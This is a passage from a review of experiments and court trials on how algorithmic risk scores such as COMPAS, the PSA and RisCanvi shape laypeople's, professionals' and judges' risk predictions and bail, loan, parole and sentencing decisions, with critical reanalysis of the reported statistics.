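| Explanation | Plain score and the facts that raised or lowered it | Similar to plain score | Similar to plain score |
| Feedback | Plain score, then the outcome after each prediction | 0.751 | 0.779 |
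| Flat forecast | 30% for every case | 0.781 | 0.806 |
| Model alone | | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Every condition with a score beat the baseline, except Feedback in the pretrial task. Only Update did reliably better than the plain score, and only slightly, by 0.008 in the pretrial task and 0.011 in lending. A participant who ignored every profile and answered 30% each time would have done as well as participants in the best pretrial condition.

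The Default condition also tests anchoring, because the model's answer was already selected and participants had to change it to disagree. Their performance did not differ significantly from performance with the plain score. The condition resembles the rule in some courts that judges must justify any departure from the instrument's recommendation, except that the online workers did not have to justify disagreeing.

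Participants in the Update condition had most of their advantage over the baseline before they saw the score for the case at hand. In the pretrial task, their first answers averaged 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw a score, and seeing the score raised their average to 0.782. Green and Chen conclude that seeing the model's percentages on earlier cases had trained people to predict better. Participants may have partly learned the usual range of risk, since guesses closer to 30% would have earned more even if they were no better at telling who was dangerous.

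Feedback had the opposite effect. On the first pretrial case, 43% of participants in that condition matched the model's percentage. After they had seen one outcome, the match rate fell to an average of 26%, and their estimates shifted towards 0% and 100%. Many people apparently began to answer as if their forecasts, like the outcomes, had to be yes or no. This lowers the average reward when it is based on squared error. For a defendant with a 30% risk, an answer of 30% earns 0.79 on average and an answer of 0% earns 0.70. Lin and colleagues had found that feedback improved predictions of violent arrest, but they counted correct yes-or-no answers, a measure that gives extreme estimates no extra penalty.

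Feedback also made people follow a model less in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave 493 people 15 practice cases and then 15 test cases. Two models disagreed on ten of the practice cases, so the researchers could choose which prediction to show and make it agree with the participant's once, five times or nine times. Early agreement had little effect on later reliance, and paying twice as much for one kind of correct answer had no detectable effect. Where early agreement was low, people who had been told the outcomes of the practice cases later agreed with the model in 66% of cases, compared with 76% for those who had not.

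That drop may have been a reasonable response to what people saw. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so the practice cases made the adviser look worse than it was on ordinary cases. The experiment also had 18 combinations of conditions, with fewer than 30 people in each on average, so it could have missed modest effects of agreement or pay.

Explanations that listed the facts behind a score did not improve accuracy in Green and Chen's experiment. Green and Chen had hoped the lists would stop people from counting those facts twice. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) tested such factual explanations alongside counterfactual ones, which describe what would have to differ about a person to change the prediction. Each kind helped with some aspect of judging the model's accuracy, fairness or calibration, but neither improved the accuracy, fairness and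 reliability of people's own predictions all at once.

### Following the model where it is accurate

People could beat a model by following it when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. To test whether participants did this, Green and Chen compared the score's influence on each prediction with the reward the model's own forecast earned on that case. Participants relied on the model more where it was more accurate in only one of ten tests, the one for explanations in the lending task. Six tests showed no relation. In the other three, all in the pretrial task, participants relied on the model less where it was more accurate.

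This test is very demanding. A forecast of 20% scores 0.96 if the defendant complies and 0.36 if the defendant does not, so the model's accuracy on a single case depends largely on an outcome that nobody can tell from the profile. Low forecasts do, predictably, tend to score higher. If the model is calibrated, a forecast of 10% scores 0.91 on average, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.75. The negative relations may therefore partly reflect reluctance to accept a low forecast, rather than a tendency to rely on the model more when it is wrong.

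Green and Chen's main concern holds despite this objection. Courts often rely on the decision-maker to catch the algorithm's errors, but these participants often departed from the model without showing any general ability to choose the right cases for doing so. More confident participants did not perform better in any condition.

Presentation changed one measure of racial disparity. With the plain score, participants' average deviation from the model was 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The gap was 0.6 points under Update and 4.1 under Feedback. Green and Chen also report that Update cut the racial gap in the score's influence by 81.5%, but they measured influence differently across conditions. Under Update they measured it relative to each person's own first answer, and in the other conditions relative to the baseline group's average.

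### Showing the score only when it may help

If people can't tell when to follow a model, software might show them its score only when the score is likely to improve their estimate. Noti and Chen (2022) built such a system in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. They started from the Update data, in which the participant's first answer was closer to the outcome than the model's in 36% of predictions. In about a third of these cases, seeing the score made the answer worse.

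A less accurate forecaster can often be closer to the outcome. Suppose 30% of defendants break the terms of release, the model always says 30%, and a person always says 10%. The person is closer for the 70% who comply, but loses more on the other 30% than they gain, so their average reward is 0.75, compared with 0.79 for the model. A system that could identify the closer forecast in each case could use it every time.

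Noti and Chen's system works in three steps:

1. The participant reads the profile and gives an estimate.
2. A second model, called the advising policy, uses the profile, the risk score and that estimate to predict whether the score is closer to the truth. It does not use the defendant's race or gender.
3. If the policy predicts that the score is closer, the participant sees it and may revise. Otherwise the first estimate stands.

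The policy is a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Noti and Chen trained it on 6,250 predictions from the control group in Green and Chen's first experiment, labelling each case by whether the score had been more accurate than the person.

Noti and Chen then recruited 1,096 new participants, who each judged 50 defendants from the same pool of 300 that Green and Chen had used. The table shows the five conditions. The squared-error score is the reward described above, and the linear score is one minus the absolute difference between the estimate and the outcome. Noti and Chen calculated error rates by counting any estimate above 30% as a prediction of high risk.

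| When the score appeared | People | Squared-error score | Linear score | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 258 | 0.719 | 0.560 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| At random | 200 | 0.755 | 0.578 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Always, after a first answer | 220 | 0.770 | 0.578 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| When the policy chose | 218 | 0.781 | 0.622 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Only when closer to the outcome | 200 | 0.825 | 0.653 | 19.6% | 37.5% |
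| Model alone | | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | | |

The last of the five human conditions used the true outcomes to decide when to show the score, so it gives an upper limit for this approach that no real system could match. The learned policy showed the score in 37% of cases and was right about whether to show it 74% of the time. Participants under this policy did better on both measures than those who always saw the score.

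Noti and Chen conclude that people with the learned policy performed as well as the model, because they scored higher than it on the linear score and lower on the squared-error score. The linear score is weak support for this conclusion because it rewards extreme answers over honest ones. Someone who believes that a defendant's risk is 30% would expect to score 0.70 by answering 0%, but only 0.58 by answering 30%. Answering 0% for all 300 defendants would have scored about 0.68, higher than any condition in the experiment. On the squared-error score, answering 30% for every defendant would have scored about 0.78, the same as the learned policy.

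The learned policy also sharply reduced false alarms but increased missed violations. A combined measure of racial disparity in errors was only slightly lower under the policy (0.145) than with constant advice (0.152), and was lowest among participants who never saw a score (0.094). The gap between Black and white defendants in how much the score influenced participants reappeared with constant advice but not under the learned policy.

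People responded more strongly to advice when it was rare. Those who saw the score every time moved 32% of the way towards it on average, while those who saw it under the learned policy moved 81% of the way. The policy's timing cannot fully explain the difference, because people who saw the score at random moved 77% of the way. Within that random group, people who received less advice followed it more closely. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suspect that people get used to constant advice, but their experiment could not isolate the cause.

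Constant advice also led people to imitate the model in their first answers. The model never gave a risk of zero, and participants who always saw its scores almost stopped giving zero themselves. Participants under the learned policy answered zero in 11% of cases, about as often as people without advice. Answers of zero were more accurate than participants' average prediction, so people who imitated the model made fewer of these better predictions.

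### Warnings about the algorithm

The Wisconsin Supreme Court requires COMPAS scores to come with warnings. Vaccaro and Waldo tested a version of these warnings and found no detectable effect on accuracy. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings more fully in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They showed 50 past cases with known outcomes to 878 American laypeople who had jury experience, and asked them to decide on bail and estimate risk.

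The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and their confidence, but not their decisions to grant or refuse bail. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. The results were essentially the same when Engel and Grgić-Hlača put the warnings in plain language or added that the machine's accuracy was low.

Unsurprisingly, the warnings did not improve accuracy. A general statement that a tool is unreliable, or may be biased against a group, doesn't show which defendants' scores are wrong. Readers can trust every score a little less, but they have no better basis for choosing which ones to reject.

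The unchanged bail decisions also show the limits of experiments that measure only predictions, because real decisions depend on more than risk. In the Pennsylvania records that Fogliato and colleagues used in 2021, judges had imprisoned 68% of people convicted of drug felonies and 21% of those convicted of drug misdemeanours, although the rearrest rates were almost equal, at 47% and 45%. A presentation that changes a risk estimate may not change such decisions, because it doesn't change the seriousness of the offence.

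### Groups instead of individuals

A majority vote had helped the crowdworkers in 2018, but they voted independently and saw no score. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether discussion would help people use COMPAS. They compared 93 individuals with 92 groups, which had 233 members in total, on Broward cases. The groups were meant to have three members, so many must have lost one. Everyone saw the defendant's profile and a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, and groups used a chatroom to agree on an answer.

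Chiang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between groups and individuals. Groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. In the chat logs, members sometimes used the algorithm's answer to settle a disagreement, which may partly explain why. Groups whose members had weighed race and the seriousness of the charge differently in an earlier task relied on COMPAS less, but they were no more accurate.

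The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. Each individual or group judged only six test cases, which gave about 550 answers on each side of the comparison, so chance could produce a difference of five or six percentage points. COMPAS was also right for only 57% of the 30 profiles from which the researchers drew these cases, so participants had less to gain from following it.

Groups were more confident when they correctly overruled COMPAS. Their accuracy was also more equal for Black and white defendants, which is fairer by one definition. But discussion removes the independence that makes a majority vote useful, especially if everyone has already seen the same advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found higher accuracy when a second person, who had not seen the algorithm's answer, settled disagreements between the first person and the algorithm.

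### Explanations about fairness

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling people about bias in an algorithm would make their parole decisions fairer. The 48 American participants, half of them Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole to people with profiles adapted from the Broward file. Each made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation from the algorithm, and 32 with a recommendation plus a chart of the algorithm's supposed racial bias. The order of the three conditions varied between participants.

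The researchers did not use a real algorithm. They generated the bias charts from random numbers and balanced the recommendations so that half were right and half wrong. This balance kept the advice from favouring either race, but also meant that nobody could become more accurate by following it. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. Participants agreed with 59% of the plain recommendations and 57% of those with a chart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

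Daish and colleagues report a large improvement in fairness. For each participant, they calculated the absolute difference between accuracy for Black candidates and accuracy for white candidates, regardless of which was higher. The average gap fell from 26.6 percentage points to 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the charts.

The number of decisions could explain this fall without any change in behaviour. A person who judges four Black and four white candidates, with a 60% chance of being right about each, will usually be more accurate for one group than the other by luck alone. The expected absolute gap is about 27 percentage points. It falls to about 19 points with 8 candidates of each race and 14 points with 16. Unbiased participants would therefore have produced nearly the same decline.

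Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found the unequal numbers of decisions had no significant effect. The calculation above suggests otherwise. Their gaps by sex follow the same pattern, falling from 24.5 points to 17.2 and then 11.0, even though the charts contained no information about sex. A fair test would need the same number of decisions in every condition.

The same problem may explain their other positive result. The share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% without advice to 63% with the charts. But half the candidates reoffended and participants were right 60% of the time, so at least 55% of all refusals taken together must have been correct even without advice. The 45% is probably an average of shares calculated separately for each participant, including people who refused parole only a few times or not at all.

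## Judges and lay participants deciding hypothetical cases

Most participants in the experiments described so far made predictions that researchers could check against a record. Bail and sentencing decisions cannot be checked this way, because a judge must also weigh liberty, punishment and cost. A few experiments have asked people to decide hypothetical cases, and some of these experiments recruited judges or prison staff.

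### From a risk estimate to a decision

Suppose two judges agree that a defendant has a 30% risk of committing an offence if released before trial. The first considers such an offence five times as bad as holding someone in jail until trial, and the second considers it twice as bad. If the harm of detention is 1, the expected harm of release is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for the first judge and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the second. The first judge therefore detains the defendant and the second does not. A judge who reasons this way detains when

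risk > harm of detention / harm of the offence

so the first judge's threshold is 20% and the second's is 50%. Neither has misjudged the defendant, and a new arrest would not prove the second judge wrong.

Better predictions change a decision only when they move the estimated risk across the threshold for detention. If both judges learned from a score that the defendant's risk was 15%, the first would switch from detention to release, while the second would have released the defendant anyway.

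Sentencing also involves punishment for past crimes. In a survey cited in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, eight in ten judges thought sentences should take into account both blame for the past crime and the risk of another. For such reasons, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish a judge's prediction from a judge's decision, and warn that an instrument can predict better than judges without improving their decisions.

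### Lay decisions on release and loans

Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score corrects a judge's estimate of risk without changing the judge's threshold. Critics, including more than 100 civil rights and social justice organisations, have worried that a score draws attention to risk and makes judges harsher. Green and Chen tried to separate the two effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021).

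The researchers recruited Mechanical Turk workers in May 2020, and 2,140 passed their checks. Of these, 1,040 judged defendants awaiting trial and 1,100 judged applicants for government home improvement loans, a setting where helping poorer households must be weighed against the risk of default. Within each setting, the researchers randomly chose who saw a model's risk percentage, which came without a recommendation. They also assigned about a quarter of participants to predict the risk for 40 people, and the rest to decide 30 cases by releasing or detaining a defendant, or by approving or refusing a loan.

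No participant both estimated risk and made decisions, because estimating risk would have made them think about it when deciding. Green and Chen instead used the average prediction about each person as a stand-in for what the decision-makers believed. They calculated this average separately for participants with and without the score.

| | Pretrial, no score | Pretrial, score | Loans, no score | Loans, score |
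|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward for predictions (squared-error measure) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Average predicted risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Defendants detained or loans refused | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Decisions that matched the outcome | 56.7% | 58.4% | 72.2% | 70.5% |

Predictions improved with the score in both settings, and much more for loans. However, loan decisions matched the outcomes slightly less often with the score than without it. Participants asked to make predictions judged the average applicant to be far safer after seeing the model's scores, but those asked to make decisions refused about as many applicants as before.

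In the pretrial setting, decisions followed perceived risk more closely when people saw the score. Each additional 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. With the score, the fitted chance of detention fell from about 28% to 22% for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and rose from about 70% to 79% for one with a perceived risk of 60%. In the loan setting, the score roughly doubled the odds of refusal at almost every level of perceived risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of refusal without the score and an 18.8% chance with it.

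Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

Detention rates fell for both Black and white defendants, but more for white defendants. Green and Chen report that the gap between the two rates grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points. The average rates they give for each group imply a smaller change, from 9.0 points (47.7% for Black defendants and 38.7% for white defendants) to 9.6 points (45.5% and 35.9%). Perhaps one calculation counts every decision and the other counts every defendant once.

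Green and Chen's abstract gives a different figure, an increase of 1.9%, which is the percentage-point rise in the racial gap in detention in a simulation of more than 4,000 defendants. The gap was 5.6 points when they let the score change only the estimates of risk, and 7.5 points when they also let it change how people acted on those estimates. Adding the change in how people acted lowered detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants.

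Green and Chen conclude that the score altered how people weigh risk. The pretrial result has another possible explanation, because Green and Chen did not know how risky each decision-maker believed a defendant to be. Suppose everyone detains defendants whose risk they put above 40%. Without a score, people disagree widely about a defendant whose average estimate is 30%, and a fair number will put the risk above 40%. A score pulls their estimates together, so fewer people detain. For a defendant whose average estimate is 60%, it leads more people to detain for the same reason. Decisions would then follow average risk more closely even though nobody had changed their threshold. Green and Chen say their data rule out increased confidence alone as the explanation, but people can agree more without being more confident.

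Reduced disagreement can't explain why loan refusals became more likely across the range. The predictors may mostly have learned from the score which numbers to use. Someone who finds an applicant mildly worrying might estimate the risk at 38% without the score and at 24% after seeing a few of the model's percentages, but would refuse the same applicants in both cases. Under either explanation, the loan results clearly show better predictions without better decisions.

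### Judges sentencing a poor or an affluent defendant

In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to choose probation, jail or prison for a hypothetical man convicted of a drug offence. Each judge read one vignette. The vignettes differed only in whether the man was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree, and in whether the file included risk assessment information. That information was the same for both men and indicated a moderate to high risk.

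| Probability of jail or prison | No risk information | Risk information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |
| Relatively affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |

Judges were more lenient towards the poor defendant without risk information, but more lenient towards the affluent one when they had it. These changes almost cancelled out, so the average incarceration rate across the two defendants stayed at about 53%. Anyone who looked only at that average would have concluded that the information had no effect.

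The two changes differ by 30.5 points. If the judges were split evenly, about 85 read each version, and a rough 95% interval for the difference is 9 to 52 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal, but the size of the reversal is very uncertain. Skeem and colleagues had tentatively expected no such interaction, which is another reason to replicate the study.

Their explanation is that judges thinking about blame may see poverty as a partial excuse, while judges thinking about future crime may see it as a sign of higher risk. On this account, the risk information shifted the judges' attention from blame to future crime. This fits the results well, but the judges' sentences alone can't confirm it. Green and Chen point out that the judges could have either given risk more weight or changed their estimates of how risky each man was. They make the same objection to a smaller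 experiment in which 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence, and a low-risk defendant a shorter one, when they saw a risk assessment.

Skeem and colleagues chose a case in which the law allowed either probation or incarceration, because irrelevant facts can influence a judge most in such cases. They say the experiment may therefore overestimate the effect, and that its results may not extend to other offences or low-risk defendants. A real judge would also have a fuller file and meet the defendant.

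### Lay participants and professionals in Catalonia

Unlike the two experiments above, *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) compared laypeople with professionals on the same cases. It used RisCanvi, the risk tool that Catalan prison staff have used since 2009. Staff rate each prisoner on 43 items, such as history of violence, drug use and family support, and the tool converts the ratings into a low, medium or high risk. Staff reports that draw on the tool inform decisions on parole and prison conditions.

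Between December 2020 and July 2021, Portela and colleagues ran the same task with 541 Catalan residents, recruited online in three rounds, and with 68 people chosen for their background. The 68 included 39 professionals recruited through the Catalan justice department, data scientists, and a few criminology students. Participants made predictions, so the study compares the two groups' forecasts and does not directly measure their decisions.

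Each participant practised on three cases with known outcomes and then judged 11 more. For each case, they read 23 facts about a released prisoner and estimated the risk that the person would return to prison for a new crime within two years. Everyone except the control groups then saw a model's estimate and could revise their own. The model was a new logistic regression built on RisCanvi's items, with an AUC of 0.75 on the cases used from the second round onwards. Some participants worked with percentages and others with a ten-point scale that ranked the person against other prisoners.

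| Average AUC | Percentage scale, before model | Percentage scale, after model | Ten-point scale, before model | Ten-point scale, after model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants, round 2 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Online participants, round 3 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Justice professionals, first group (25 people) | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Justice professionals, second group (14 people) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

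In the study by Portela and colleagues, professionals had AUCs between 0.55 and 0.64 before seeing the model, and online participants in rounds 2 and 3 had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.64. The online control groups in those rounds, who never saw the model, reached 0.65. For unaided prediction, these figures don't support the study's conclusion that professionals performed better in general. The specially recruited participants had a higher unaided score, but part of it came from data scientists and from four criminology students, who did best.

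The study had no control group of professionals, so their unaided skill may be higher than measured. Portela and colleagues suspect that people put less effort into their first answer when they know they will get help, and all the professionals knew they would.

With the model's help, professionals using percentages did better than online participants. People with professional or academic training in the field also revised their estimates in 37% of cases, compared with 26% for online participants and 13% for data scientists. So the professionals were, if anything, more willing than laypeople to take advice. But some of them believed they were looking at RisCanvi, the algorithm they use at work, although they had been told otherwise, and their trust in a familiar tool may not extend to a new one.

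All these differences depend on very few cases. Three of the 11 people in the test had returned to prison, which leaves only 3 × 8 = 24 pairs for calculating each participant's AUC. A group that misreads one of the three reoffenders does badly on a third of the pairs. Recruiting more participants would not fix this, since everyone judged the same 11 people. The second group of professionals was also small, with only six people using percentages and eight using the ten-point scale.

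*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that assessments are most accurate when trained professionals can overrule a model, but the results do not support that claim. In three of the four comparisons above, professionals who had seen the model still ranked people less accurately than the model alone, which scored 0.75. In the fourth they scored 0.77, which is too close to 0.75 to show that their changes helped.

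Portela and colleagues also held group discussions with 13 participants, six of whom worked with the justice department. These six professionals considered a risk above 30% high and a reason for concern, while some data scientists did not consider even 50% high. Like the two judges with different thresholds, two such people could agree on a prisoner's risk and still make different recommendations.

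### Carrying lay results over to professionals

Green and Chen defend using lay participants by citing research in which judges showed many of the same cognitive and racial biases as other people. In some studies of financial decisions, professionals were more prone to such effects than laypeople. But Green and Chen also cite evidence that experts use algorithmic forecasts less effectively, and that some judges resist risk tools because they dislike the idea of software replacing or monitoring them, a reason that doesn't apply to online workers, who have no professional standing to protect.

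The Catalan results give some support for using laypeople to study whether a score changes estimates, since the score changed estimates in both groups. Laypeople's responses are a poor basis for predicting how much a score would change a professional's estimate, or whether the professional would act on it. Skeem and colleagues' result would have been hard to predict from lay experiments on prediction, because it seems to depend on how judges balance blame against risk.

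Professionals' decisions also depend on court procedures. Knes, Lowder and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making*, gave three randomized vignettes to 146 Americans who work in criminal justice. Respondents were less likely to release a defendant without bail when no defence lawyer attended the first hearing, or when the court used a traditional bail system. Giving them structured guidelines made no detectable difference. Defence lawyers were the largest group, at 37%, and about a quarter were pretrial services officers. Only 8% were judges, a dozen people at most, so the study provides little evidence about judges in particular.

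*Algorithms and Legal Decisions* is a registered randomized experiment in which prosecutors recommend sentences with or without a risk score. The score is modelled on tools used abroad and in Czech prisons. The prosecutors then answer questions about how they decided and what outcome they expect. Prosecutors are worth studying separately because their recommendations can influence a sentence before any judge considers the score.

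Nobody went to jail or came to harm because of an answer in any of these experiments. Green and Chen's decision-makers earned $3 whatever they chose. A judge may face public blame for releasing someone who then commits a serious crime, but will probably never find out that a person they detained was harmless. That imbalance could lead judges to detain people at lower levels of risk in real cases than in hypothetical ones, and it is hard to reproduce in a vignette.

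A vignette also guarantees that the participant sees the score. A researcher interviewed 23 criminal judges and other legal officials in one American state and reported, in an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that judges routinely ignored their risk tool. Some did not know that their courtroom was supposed to use one. An experiment can estimate what happens when a judge reads a score, but the effect on a court also depends on how often judges read it.

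The score is fixed in an experiment, but people who use it at work may help to produce it. Professionals in Portela and colleagues' discussions said that they sometimes offset a high rating on one RisCanvi item with a lower rating on another, so that the total matched their own view of the prisoner. When they do this, their agreement with the tool does not show that it influenced them. Participants in the experiment received completed ratings, so they could not make such adjustments.

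Other people may also use the score later. Staff using RisCanvi can lower a computed risk if they justify the change. Singh and Castillo cite reports of several cases in which staff lowered the risk but prosecutors used the original high score to argue against parole.

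## Evidence from courts that use risk scores

Court records show what judges decide when a real person's liberty is at stake. They are poor evidence of whether judges or scores predict better, because they don't show what detained people would have done if released, and seldom show what the judge was trying to achieve.

### Missing outcomes and unstated aims

Suppose a judge detains 30 of 100 defendants, and an algorithm would have released ten of those 30. Nobody knows whether the ten would have come to court and stayed out of trouble. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They can estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that the ten would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores. But the judge may have detained the ten for a good reason that the scores leave out, such as a threat described in a police affidavit. In that case, the ten would be riskier than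 the released defendants, and the estimate would make the algorithm look better than it is.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in one American city. Without knowing how detained defendants would have behaved if released, the study could only place the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm between 0% and 98%. The two ends of that range come from assuming that every detained defendant would have behaved or that every one would have misbehaved.

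The other difficulty is that judges weigh more than risk, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem. A judge who gives a 19-year-old probation may know that 19-year-olds reoffend a lot. Bail decisions are easier to study than sentences because the law often limits bail judges to considering the risk of a missed court date or a new offence.

Missing outcomes are easier to handle when a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge then gets a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release more than others. Researchers can start with the people a lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know, and have the algorithm "detain" the riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. If a smaller share of the remaining people get into trouble than of those the stricter judge released, the algorithm ranked the defendants better.

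Angelova and colleagues estimate how all low-scoring defendants would behave if released by extrapolating from judges with different release rates. Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants, and 12% of those released miss court or get arrested. A second judge releases 90%, and 13.5% of those released do so. A straight line through these points reaches 15% at a release rate of 100%. Data from dozens of judges would support the line better, but extending it beyond the highest observed release rate still assumes that the trend continues.

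### Simulated gains in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) make the best-known case for a large algorithmic advantage. They trained boosted trees on bail cases from New York City and simulated the results of letting the model decide. The model could have cut crime, which here mostly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The city could not have achieved both reductions in full.

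Gains of that size are possible only if judges make large mistakes, and Kleinberg and colleagues found some. The extra people jailed by strict judges came from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than being the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would release. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and jail low-risk people who faced a serious one. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions applied a typical judge's habits the same way every time. It did better than the judges, which suggests that inconsistency caused some of their mistakes.

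The simulation depends on several assumptions. Random assignment can't show how defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would have behaved if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of guesses. They also checked whether judges might have been avoiding jailing people with jobs or families, and the gains remained.

Ashesh Rambachan later reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing those judges' decisions where they went wrong was an improvement under every policy preference considered, while replacing all decisions was better only under some.

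All of these figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides alone, with no judge able to overrule its scores.

### The randomized trial in Dane County

The first randomized trial of a modern risk score in court tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases, court staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA scores, the facts they were based on and a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court. For odd-numbered cases, the judge got no printout.

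The published results cover 1,891 people from the first year, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The trial randomized cases rather than judges. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) write in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that "the same human judge" decided cases with and without the PSA. The trial therefore included very few judges, possibly just one.

Ben-Michael and colleagues published the counts needed to compare the decisions with the recommendations:

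| | No PSA shown (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, where the PSA recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail, where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, the same rate at which the judge agreed with the PSA without seeing it. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

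The last row of the table shows why Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on decisions. The judge set cash bail more often for people the PSA scored as risky and less often for the others, and the two changes almost cancelled out. They also found hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women. The share of women who got a signature bond rose from 79% to 84%, but with 400 women in the data, chance could easily produce that difference.

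Whether the decisions improved is harder to say, because of the missing outcomes. A judge can make two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, or setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved on a signature bond. Nobody observes the second kind. But random assignment gives both groups about the same share of people who would have behaved. If fewer of them appear among the signature bonds in one group, more of them must have received cash bail there. In percentages of all cases in each group,

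change in errors = change in (signature bond, misbehaved) − change in (signature bond, behaved)

In the counts published by Imai and colleagues, the share of people who got a signature bond and were arrested again fell by 1.1 points with the PSA, and the share who got one and were not arrested rose by 0.7 points, so errors over new arrests fell by nearly 2 points. By the same calculation, errors rose by about 1 point for missed court dates and 2 points for violent arrests. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for the facts of each case, found no significant change in errors for any of the three outcomes.

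### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial reasonably powered and conclude from its null result that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. The trial was large enough to rule out a big change in how often the judge set cash bail. A rough 95% interval for that change runs from a decrease of about 3.5 percentage points to an increase of about 4.

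The study was much too small to show whether decisions improved. For new arrests, the same kind of interval runs from an error rate 9 points lower to one more than 5 points higher. Ben-Michael and colleagues' adjustments should narrow this interval somewhat, but not enough to change that conclusion.

The PSA moved only about 6% of decisions towards its recommendation. Even if every one of those changes had corrected an error, the error rate would have fallen by about 6 percentage points, and a trial of this size would have had roughly a one in three chance of detecting that. If 60% of the changes had corrected errors and 40% had introduced them, the error rate would have fallen by about 1 point. Detecting a fall that small reliably would take more than 150,000 cases, far more than the perhaps 4,700 in the full trial.

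The trial's design may also have hidden some of the PSA's effect. A judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases can learn what it usually recommends and use that knowledge in the other half. Green and Chen's online participants seem to have done this, as their unaided first answers improved after they had seen scores for other defendants. Such learning would make the trial's two groups more alike and the PSA's influence look smaller than it was.

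### The PSA alone against the judge alone

The PSA did not set bail for any group in the trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated upper and lower limits on how well it would have done. The PSA alone would have set cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. Its overall error rate for violent arrests was also significantly higher. If an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent arrest that bail would have prevented, the judge's own decisions were better. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. The data were inconclusive below these thresholds and did not favour the PSA at any value.

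This result reflects the severity of the recommendations more than the accuracy of the scores. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge working alone set it in 25%. Only about 6% of the people in the trial were arrested for a violent offence, so anyone who sets cash bail for 36% of defendants to prevent violence will be wrong about at least 30 in every 100 defendants, however well the score ranks them. The county could have fixed much of this by moving the cut-off for recommending cash bail.

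Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-weight language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It was harsher than the judge too and made more errors overall.

### Sentencing in Virginia

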